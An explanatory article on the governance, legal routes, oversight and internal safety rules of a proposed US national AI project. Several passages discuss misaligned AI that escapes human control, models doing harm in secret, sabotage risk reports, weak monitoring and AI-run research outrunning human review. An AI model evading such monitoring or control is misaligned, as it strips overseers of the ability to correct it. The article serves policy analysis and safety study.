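# Governance, Oversight and Safety of a US National AI Project

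## What a US national AI project is and who has proposed one

A US national AI project would be a federally directed effort to build artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than human experts before any other country does. No such project exists yet. The government could create one by nationalizing AI companies, contracting with them or founding a new agency, and writers use the phrase for all three. Much of the debate goes back to a 2024 forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and a recommendation to Congress the same year by a commission on relations with China. People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, oppose starting a project and have written a detailed account of how one might fail.

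The case for a project rests on several linked ideas, starting with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Those tasks include AI research. If AI systems can do that research, each improved system can carry out the next round faster, which may cause a burst of progress that researchers call an intelligence explosion. That could lead to superintelligence, AI that substantially exceeds humans in all strategically important activities. A country that had superintelligence while its rivals did not might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning capabilities so far ahead that it could impose its will on all others. A country's "lead" here means the months or years by which its AI development is ahead of another's.

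The chain can break in two places. First, a trained AI model consists of numbers called model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model, so a single theft could wipe out a lead. Second, developers have no reliable way to give a system exactly the goals they intend, and a system that pursues other goals is misaligned. If misaligned systems acted against human interests and people could no longer stop or correct them, that would be loss of control.

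### A forecast of government control

In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Aschenbrenner predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He also thinks government control would be the least bad arrangement, but his main claim is that such a project will happen whether or not people want it.

Aschenbrenner reasons that governments ignore a distant threat and then act all at once. He cites the spring of 2020, when the United States went within weeks from dismissing Covid to closing the country and appropriating more than a tenth of GDP. The atomic bomb project followed the same pattern more slowly. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months to receive $6,000 for his research, and a US committee at first ignored a British finding of March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable. The full effort began that December.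 For AI, Aschenbrenner expects the government to act after a frightening demonstration, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons, or after the discovery that Chinese spies have penetrated the leading laboratories.

Aschenbrenner compares the project to the Defense Department's work with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He thinks outright nationalization is possible but does not expect it. The AI laboratories, the big cloud computing companies and the government might form a joint venture, perhaps through defense contracts, and in practice it would belong to the national security state. The companies would join "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), in the way that AI companies made commitments to the White House in 2023. A few hundred core researchers would then move to a secure site, while a crash program built a trillion-dollar computing cluster. Congress would have to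 take part, both to provide the money and to check the executive. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner adds that Congress and even the vice president did not know of the Manhattan Project, and suggests that this time key officials should need Senate confirmation.

He predicted that the mood in Washington would darken around 2026 or 2027 and officials would ask whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project. The project would be under way between late 2026 and 2028, an intelligence explosion would follow in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence would exist by 2030.

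By December 2026 the United States still had no national AI project, though officials were comparing AI to the Manhattan Project and companies were spending heavily on it. Energy Secretary Chris Wright was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" as early as February 2025, which the nuclear policy scholar Rebecca Gibbons (2026) cites in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* as one sign of how common the comparison has become. Companies such as Google and Microsoft spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. But the laboratories have not merged, and Congress has not appropriated trillions for chips and power. Gibbons wrote in September 2026 that individual company heads still decide whether to release powerful models. The government has intervened in narrower ways, which the next section describes.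 Aschenbrenner's window runs to 2028, so his prediction remains open, but the parts that have come true so far are mostly those that private firms could achieve without the government.

### The proposal to Congress

Five months after the essay, Congress received the idea as a formal recommendation. US policy circles were already receptive. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how, after the release of ChatGPT, they came to believe that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever reached it first would dominate permanently. Anyone who holds all three beliefs will find it hard to avoid concluding that the United States must win the race.

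The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), dated November 19, is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of economic relations with China. All 12 members voted for the report, and they ranked ten of its 32 recommendations as the most important.

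They proposed that Congress give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, so that the government could make commitments beyond a single budget year. They also proposed that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to items in the AI supply chain. A DX rating is the top rank in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System and obliges suppliers to fill the rated orders ahead of others.

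The recommendation includes no safety conditions or oversight, and leaves open who would control the finished system. The Commission was more specific elsewhere. It proposed prior approval and ongoing oversight for Chinese involvement in US biotechnology companies. It also proposed a joint task force for export controls, and named its member departments and the official who should oversee it.

Most of the evidence in the Commission's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) points to an American lead. The Commission found the United States ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. It cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass production of leading-edge logic chips, and a statement by Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, that Chinese companies were at least two years behind in AI development. But it also cited more than $150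 billion of state-led Chinese investment in semiconductors since 2014, and analysts who thought by mid-2024 that two Chinese models had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4 on some measures. This is good evidence that China is working hard to catch up in commercial and military AI, but it doesn't show that China has a program to build AGI. The Commission also described waste in China's state-directed technology funding, including that most of the funds meant to steer capital into strategic industries fall short of their ambitions, but it did not consider whether an American program might have the same problems.

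### Whether China is racing

The journalist Garrison Lovely attacked the recommendation on the day it appeared, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. Commissioner Jacob Helberg had told Reuters that China "is racing towards AGI", but Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the 793-page report, all in the sections recommending an American race. He argued that the Commission would have included solid evidence of a Chinese race if it had any, though he did not claim that China wasn't racing.

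That inference is reasonable but not certain, because the Commission also received classified briefings and put some of what it learned into a classified annex. Lovely's own evidence about Chinese intentions is also thin. He relied on a 2017 Chinese government plan that aimed for an AI industry worth one trillion renminbi by 2030. That target looks like ordinary industrial policy, but a plan that old is little evidence of Beijing's thinking in 2024. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a later Asia Society analysis, supports him on different grounds, arguing that the United States is investing in an arms race while China increasingly competes to spread its technology and build platforms that others adopt.

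Lovely also listed technical errors. The Commission wrote of "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI, a company, as a closed model. These errors are embarrassing but don't by themselves invalidate the proposal. His complaint about the definition of AGI is more serious. In one sentence, the Commission defined AGI both as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities" in every cognitive domain and as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A program to match people would stop at a different point and carry different dangers from a program to surpass the best of them. Congress could not tell from this text which one it would be funding.

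Two commissioners defended the idea to Axios in February 2025. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed it to the other commissioners, said the project would have to rely on contracts with AI companies, just as the Manhattan and Apollo programs had relied on contractors. He said the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. When asked about loss of control, he said he would rather the US government have the capability than the Chinese government. He acknowledged that there were risks along the way, which the country would have to confront. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, said he was not worried about the lack of regulation and would be more concerned if the US were complacent while China surged ahead.

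On the evidence, Kuiken replied that the country should assume China's progress could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report it. This is a good reason to watch China closely, but a poor one for a crash program, because it would justify one whatever the evidence about China showed. His answer on loss of control has a similar gap. It settles which government should hold a system that obeys its owner, but the worry was about systems that don't obey.

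### How the project could fail

MIRI's Technical Governance Team describes the scenario in far more detail than the Commission did. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) builds on Aschenbrenner's essay and on writing by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In this version, the government takes growing control of domestic AI development to keep powerful AI away from rival states and terrorists and to advance its own, probably by automating AI research. If the resulting superintelligence did what its developers intended, which Barnett and Scher say would be miraculous, the United States could use it to gain a decisive strategic advantage, shut down competing projects and perhaps force other countries into an American-led order.

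They see seven ways for this to go wrong, in roughly the order in which they would arise:

1. **Insufficient lead.** China overtakes the United States.
2. **Proliferation.** Terrorists get hold of advanced AI and use it to make biological weapons.
3. **War.** Russia threatens nuclear war if the United States attempts an intelligence explosion.
4. **Hardware or software limits.** Further progress takes more computing power than the country owns.
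5. **Misalignment.** Aligning AI turns out to be easy, but developers in a hurry fail at it anyway.
6. **No decisive strategic advantage.** Even superintelligence cannot prevent a nuclear-armed rival from striking back.
7. **Governance failure.** Someone uses the AI to seize power.

Some of these would be disappointments rather than disasters. A project that reached the limits of its hardware, for example, might hurt nobody. But any one of the seven would defeat the project's purpose, so success means avoiding them all. Barnett and Scher don't assign probabilities. As an illustration, if the project had an independent 90% chance of avoiding each one, its chance of avoiding all seven would be about 48% (0.9^7).

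They rate the project's risks against those of three alternatives. "Light-Touch" is close to the present arrangement, in which companies develop AI with little government interference. In "Threat of Sabotage", great powers hold each other back by threatening to disrupt rival projects. One of the risks is "bad lock-in", in which harmful conditions become permanent, for instance under a stable global dictatorship.

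| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are the two researchers' judgments. They consider a national project no worse than the present course on loss of control, much better on misuse, and worse on the danger of war and lasting tyranny. They expect less misuse because fewer people would have access to dangerous systems and one authority could impose safeguards. The low rating for misuse also depends on security good enough to prevent the second failure on their list.

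Barnett and Scher call the project reckless, but they study it because they think the government is likely to try it, and because some preparation could make it slightly safer or help its leaders notice that they should stop. Much of the groundwork would also serve the course they prefer, a Halt, which is their term for an internationally agreed moratorium on frontier AI development that might last decades. Export controls, protection of model weights and knowledge of what other countries can do would all help to enforce a Halt, and a country that had already merged its AI developers would have fewer of them to stop. They first ask for an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to carry out a Halt, which governments could build before they agree on whether to use it. They concede that the plan assumes enough international consensus and workable enforcement, neither of which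 is assured.

Much of Barnett and Scher's disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about how long the safety problems would take to solve. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead so that it can use part of it for safety work, and he imagines the country having to decide whether to delay a training run by three months. Barnett and Scher think the problems may take years or decades. A modest lead could be enough if he is right about the difficulty, but if they are right, no lead that anyone now forecasts would be long enough. It would then hardly matter which country built superintelligence first, since a misaligned one would be just as deadly if the United States built it as if China did.

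### The Manhattan Project comparison

Nearly everyone in this debate compares a national AI project to the Manhattan Project, and the comparison is more accurate in some respects than in others. Spending is the easiest to check. Barnett and Scher put spending on the Manhattan and Apollo programs at about half a percent of GDP in their peak years. US GDP is now a little over $30 trillion a year, so the same share would be roughly $150 billion. The hundreds of billions that Astral Codex Ten reports for private data centers already exceed that, although several competing firms divide the sum and much of the equipment serves ordinary customers. A program on the Manhattan scale would therefore not raise AI spending to a new order of magnitude, but the government could add secrecy, protection against foreign spies and the power to make rival companies pool their chips. Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar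 cluster would take over 3 percent of GDP if the government paid for it in one year, more than six times the Manhattan share.

Kuiken is right that industry built the bomb under contract, but private firms made components. Aschenbrenner notes that the government has never let a company possess a complete nuclear weapon. AI companies, by contrast, hold the finished product from the start.

The rivalry is also less clear than in 1942, when American scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment that Lovely appended to his article, observed that this rationale no longer held once it was clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious project, and that the bomb's success then gave the Soviet Union every reason to build its own. He asked what the United States would do with a year's lead in AGI if it was unwilling to use force against the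 programs that its success would provoke. The Commission's recommendation does not answer this question. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) suspects more broadly that people choose historical parallels that ended tolerably. The nuclear arms race was managed and the West won the Cold War, so calling AI a new Manhattan Project suggests that it will end tolerably too.

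Gibbons objects to the nuclear analogy on more practical grounds. She finds it useful for drawing attention to individuals with enormous responsibility, such as the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. But a nuclear launch kills directly, within half an hour, whereas an AI company releases a general-purpose model to the public and the damage comes later, from people who use it maliciously. Nuclear weapons have no counterpart to that release. A national project would narrow the difference, since it would presumably not release its most dangerous models to the public. It would also move the decisions from several chief executives to the government, and perhaps to the president alone.

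## How the government could take control, and who would oversee it

The president's share of this power would depend on how the government set up the project. Existing law allows contracts with AI companies and some compulsory orders under the Defense Production Act. A new agency or nationalization would need an act of Congress.

### Contracts with companies

Contracts would be the easiest way to start, and both Aschenbrenner and Kuiken expected a project to rely on them. Companies can refuse contracts, so the government would need to offer them something. Barnett and Scher suggest money, computing power, good data, less bureaucracy and help with security. Help with security may be the strongest inducement. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to keep determined states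 from stealing model weights.

Contracts also determine what the government may do with a model, and in early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over those terms. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On February 24, Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials had given the company until that Friday to comply. If it refused, they might declare it a supply-chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act and use its software anyway. By Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat to use the Act, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Instead, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and imposed a government-wide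 ban on the company. Lawfare argued that the designation went beyond what the statute authorizes.

Anthropic's refusal was a kind of check, since under "any lawful use" terms only the law would have limited the military's use of the model. Refusing was expensive for the company, and the check would disappear if the government owned the model.

### Compulsory orders under the Defense Production Act

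The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president more leverage. Under Title I, he can require a company to accept a contract he considers necessary for the national defense and to fill it ahead of other orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Barnett and Scher name Title I as one way to bring American developers into a project.

Hastings-Woodhouse explains how the government could use these powers to end frontier training outside the project without any change of ownership. It would place priority orders for chips and data center capacity, and other laboratories would have to wait for what was left. If they still had enough to train frontier models, the president could declare computing power scarce and essential to defense, and then control its distribution across the whole market. Companies outside the project would keep their staff and patents but would lack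 the computing power to train a large model. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Act appears to allow this, but notes that experts dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

The Act is better suited to obtaining chips and data center capacity, which are standard products, than a new model trained to the government's specification. The regulations under the Act let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply. For this reason, Lawfare concluded after Hegseth's threat that the Act's reach depended entirely on what he demanded of Anthropic. The government also cannot use the Act to make researchers stay in their jobs.

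The Act has a mild precedent for use on AI. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to require companies to tell the government about very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Presidents have wide discretion over what counts as national defense. In July 2025 Congress provided $1 billion for purchases under the Defense Production Act, with no further direction in the statute on how to use it. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that some of the money went to energy projects, including up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants and $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Trump had formally determined that natural gas capacity and grid equipment were essential to defense. A president could plausibly make a similar determination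 about computing power.

The Defense Production Act is in force as of early December 2026, but most of it expires on December 11. Congress has to renew it periodically, and in December 2025 moved the expiry date to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill that became law on September 2, set the December 11 date. A pending bill would extend the Act by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

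A lapse in the Defense Production Act would slow a project without stopping it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, records lapses from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot award new priority contracts, but work under existing ones continues, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Some provisions never expire, including an antitrust defense for companies that cooperate under government-sponsored agreements. A joint venture of rival laboratories would probably need that defense.

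These renewals give Congress a regular chance to attach conditions. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned in February that Hegseth would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind the Act if he used it against American companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). But Congress included its two latest extensions in much larger bills that members had other reasons to pass.

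### A new agency

The closest precedent for a dedicated agency is the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created in 1946 to take over the Manhattan Project's work from the Army. Its leaders were civilians who needed Senate confirmation. The government owned the fissile material and the plants that produced it, while contractors ran most of the plants. A joint committee of the House and Senate had a legal right to full and current information about the work.

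Congress could write a similar charter for AI, setting out the agency's purpose, its leadership and what it must report. This would give lawmakers more control than any other route if they acted early. Congress wrote the atomic charter a year after the United States had used the bomb. A president in a hurry could likewise start an AI project, through contracts or inside an existing department, before Congress wrote a charter for it.

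### Nationalization

A president probably could not seize an AI company on his own authority. In April 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. Courts still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the president defies Congress's will.

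The original Defense Production Act gave the government the power to requisition property, but Truman's lawyers considered that power too slow for the emergency. Congress let it lapse in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes, so a president who seized a laboratory today would have less statutory support than Truman had. *Youngstown* does not prevent priority orders, because Congress has authorized them, but it could apply if a president used them so broadly that they amounted to a seizure.

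Congress could authorize a seizure, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay for what it took, which could be hundreds of billions of dollars for a leading laboratory. Strict regulation can also count as a taking if it destroys enough of a company's value. *The Nationalization of AI Labs*, an unsigned overview, suggests that mandatory licenses, limits on computing power and forced sharing of models could all lead to takings claims.

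These limits are a problem for the most radical proposal of 2026. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for the government to use the Defense Production Act to take AI companies from their owners without compensation. He argues that a few untrustworthy men hold a weapon of mass destruction, and that the public must win a contest over sovereignty. The law professor Dan Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, remarks that a truly socialist president should read the Act carefully, since it seems to contemplate fairly heavy-handed control of the economy. But the Act only allows the government to control production. It no longer includes a requisition power, and the Constitution would require payment even if Congress restored it. Nationalization also conflicts with Ackerman's objection to AI becoming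 embedded in the "Security State", because it would put the models directly in that state's hands.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 percent public stake in the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials have held preliminary talks with companies about acquiring shares. Adam Thierer opposes both ideas in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that competition shows which products and methods work, and that under public ownership officials would choose the winners. He would deal with the risks through general regulation and broad taxes.

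This is a good argument against owning AI companies in order to share their profits, because taxes could do that with less disruption. It is weaker against a national project, because advocates of a project see competition between companies as part of the danger. Thierer would have to show that regulation could provide the secrecy and security they want.

### Control by steps

The government may be able to combine several routes to control instead of choosing one. In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) expect it to use more policy levers as its security concerns grow, until the boundary between regulation and nationalization blurs. They think combinations of these levers would satisfy the government in nearly all scenarios, and that it would turn to total nationalization only as a last resort. One of them added, in a reply to a reader, that owning frontier AI is different from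 controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. Thierer uses "soft" nationalization differently, to mean equity stakes and profit sharing, which might give the government money but little say over the models.

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok disputes the premise that military importance leads to government control. Armies cannot fight without electricity, steel, explosives and computers, yet none of these had a Manhattan Project. The government buys them on an open market and keeps only the last steps of weapons production secret. A rival that understands power stations still cannot build a B-2 bomber. The government oversees an unusually large share of the supply chain for nuclear weapons. If AI resembles electricity, a general input that becomes a weapon only after much further work, then the government can keep buying it without taking control of its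 development.

The disagreement depends mainly on how much work is left once a model exists. When Tabarrok wrote in 2024, models needed a lot of extra software before they could carry out long tasks. Models now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a thief who copied the weights would get much of the capability. That weakens the comparison with electricity. He may still be right that a Manhattan-style project is not inevitable, and Cheng and Katzke would agree. But events so far fit the stepwise account better, because the government did not act like an ordinary customer in 2026. It threatened one supplier with compulsion and then forced it to withdraw products.

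### What is left of oversight

Each route gives outsiders different ways to check the project, at least in principle. The table below includes inspectors general, who are the internal watchdogs of federal departments.

| Route | Congress | Courts | Inspectors general | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Approves the money and can attach conditions | Hear disputes, mostly from the companies | Audit the department and its contractors | Can request the department's records, but not the companies' own |
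| Defense Production Act | Must renew the Act | Hear challenges from companies that receive orders | Audit the department that issues the orders | Has little access to individual orders |
| New agency | Writes the charter and confirms the leaders | Decide whether the agency obeys its charter | Get an office in the agency if Congress creates one | Can use open-records law unless Congress makes an exception |
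| Nationalization | Must authorize it and pay for it | Rule on its legality and on compensation | Depend on where the government places the company | Owns the company, with only the access Congress grants |

Secrecy would weaken oversight by Congress, the courts, the public and inspectors general. For the most sensitive military programs, the secretary of defense can restrict reporting to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee. Those few members may not be able to consult their staff or warn their colleagues, who then vote on a budget they cannot see. In court, the government can withhold evidence as a state secret, which sometimes ends the case. Open-records law exempts classified information. The secretary of defense can also stop an inspector general's investigation on national security grounds, though Congress must be told.

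Another weakness of inspectors general is that the president can remove them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

Barnett and Scher ask what the leadership of a project should look like, and how it could be publicly accountable, "if this is a goal". Nothing in current law makes public accountability a goal. They also ask how a partnership with companies might turn into full nationalization. Under contracts, that could happen through a series of amendments that no one outside ever read. A project has to keep its weights and algorithms secret, but it could still provide some accountability by publishing its budget, its purpose, the names of its leaders and the rules for using what it builds.

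### What the government had done by December 2026

The government has not announced a project to build frontier AI under its own direction. The closest program is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and placed under the Energy Department. By July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and selected 278 projects from over 5,000 applications, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). The mission includes training specialized models on federal scientific data, but its purpose is to speed up research in other sciences, not to build AGI. It shows that a president can start a large AI program inside an existing department without waiting for a new agency.

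The government has gone further in controlling what companies release. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, calls the result licensing in practice.

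A company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks has good reason to volunteer for government review. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has since reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Outsiders have few ways to judge those reviews. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The courts offer limited help because Congress exempted export control decisions from most ordinary judicial review. The government has therefore been able to take control step by step, with almost no oversight and without needing a new law.

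Officials have also centralized AI policy. On September 29 Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an era. The order changes the government's name for AI in general and does not announce a program to build AI that surpasses people. The administration released an accord with AI companies the same day, and the vice president praised its preference for working with them over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

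The Super Intelligence Force followed on October 4. Trump gave it the job of coordinating the federal effort to keep America ahead, as ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) reported. It is a policy task force with a 120-day term, so its recommendations are due around the start of February 2027. Scott Kupor, a co-chair, told Curi that it might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies, and he argued that rigid legislation could quickly become obsolete. He and other officials put more trust in outside audits that go directly to company boards, because securities law gives boards strong reasons to act on them. Those audits depend on private companies with shareholders, so a national project run as a government laboratory would lose the form of oversight that the administration now prefers.

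### Bills before Congress

Three proposals in Congress would give some of this a legal basis. None had become law by December 4, when Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The three proposals differ in how early the government could step in. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities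 grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

For a national project, the evaluators inside companies would probably matter most. A project might never release its most powerful model, so a rule that applies only at release could miss it. But all three proposals assume that a company develops the AI and the government inspects it. If the Pentagon or the Energy Department developed it instead, a regulator in the Commerce Department would have to block another part of the executive branch, and both would answer to the president who had ordered the project.

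## Safety rules inside the project and the decision to stop

A regulator in one department could hardly block a project that the president had ordered, so much of the project's safety would depend on its own rules. Hastings-Woodhouse has drafted a detailed set of them. She assumes that the government has already brought AGI development into a single project, and takes no position on whether it should. Her proposals draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She doesn't say how many people she interviewed, who they were or how she turned their answers into proposals, so her seven "safety features" have to be judged on her arguments and precedents.

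| Feature | What it requires | Who decides | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Reports at regular intervals, after set increases in computing power (adjusted for better algorithms), and whenever a model shows a listed capability | Technical teams report to leaders, auditors and risk monitors | Leaders learn of a danger too late |
| Pause protocols | Risk thresholds, emergency halts and checkpoints | Technical staff or the president can start a halt, and the board rules on ending it | Training continues while people seek permission to stop it |
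| Board oversight | Civilian experts with legal power over training and internal use | Congress creates the board, and its members vote | Project leaders approve their own work |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team to test the safety methods, another to estimate the chance of catastrophe | Both teams advise, and the board and leaders act | Weak safeguards look sound, or estimates bend to suit a decision |
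| Geopolitics division | Intelligence on rivals and plans for crises | An office separate from the developers | Leaders take risks to win a race that isn't happening |
| Verification project | Technology to check compliance with a treaty | An Energy Department laboratory | Countries want to stop but can't trust each other |
| Automated research plan | Limits on AI systems that do research, and safety work for them | Safety teams write it, and the board approves it | Research outruns human supervision |

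Most of these features depend on the board. Hastings-Woodhouse would model its membership on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five Senate-confirmed experts, no more than three of them from one party. The Energy Department has to answer that board's recommendations but can reject them, whereas her board could forbid a training run. Her board would rule only on technical safety and leave strategy to others. She concedes that the line between safety and strategy is blurred, since fear of a rival could influence how much risk the members accept. She also doesn't discuss how a president could remove members, which matters a great deal because the board's job includes holding up the president's own project.

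### The safety case

The developers would have to present a safety case to the board at each of a series of checkpoints: before a model's main training, after it, before anyone uses the model inside the project, and before the model gets access to more data, computers or other systems. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A supermajority of the board would have to accept the safety case. If the developers could not make the case, the work would stop, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

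Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an argument of this kind. Anthropic concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Put simply, it argued that the models probably can't do much harm in secret, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm. It gave evidence for each claim. The company had tried out a similar argument on its older models a year earlier, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

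The evaluation group METR reviewed the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

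Barnett and Scher cite a sequence of safety cases for increasingly capable AI. Developers can begin by arguing that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe. When that stops being true, they have to show that people could contain it, later that it has no inclination to cause harm, and eventually that people can safely defer to its judgment. Anthropic's case still relies on the first argument. That is a serious problem for a national project to build superintelligence, because its goal is a system for which that argument would be false. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that developers will be able to train very advanced models before they can make a watertight safety case for them, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

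A government board might have better access than METR did. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared. Board members with clearances could inspect the monitoring itself. But METR published its criticism. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't, whereas a national project would probably classify such a document from the start.

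Even with more access, auditors would still need to know what to look for. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that people are talking about auditing AI companies before the science is ready, because the companies don't yet make structured, standardized claims that anyone could cleanly verify. Auditors would have the same problem at a government laboratory.

### Limits on AI-run research

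The board's most important decision would probably be how much of the research to hand over to AI. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the safety teams to write a plan for the board to approve, with red lines on how much authority AI systems may hold and how far they may speed up the work. The board could also limit a model to certain jobs, for example by letting it run safety experiments but not design its own successor.

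Hastings-Woodhouse calls for a hard speed limit because people have to check the work. She estimates that if AI made development 30 times faster, keeping up could take at least 30 times as many hours of human review. A team that spends a tenth of its time on review today would need all of its time for review at ten times the speed, and at higher speeds some of the work would go unchecked. AI could help with the checking, but then people would have to trust the AI reviewers. She doesn't propose a number for the limit, so the project would have to choose one while its leaders were under pressure to set it high.

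A speed limit also works only if someone can measure the speed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The evaluators had extensive private data, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted as open to several interpretations. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. A board inside the project could read all the redacted evidence, but might be no more certain what it meant.

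OpenAI and Anthropic have since disagreed about how to measure capability. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. These limits resemble Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints but would apply across companies. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. If a model gives probability *p* to each word that comes next, its perplexity is exp(−average of ln *p*). A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

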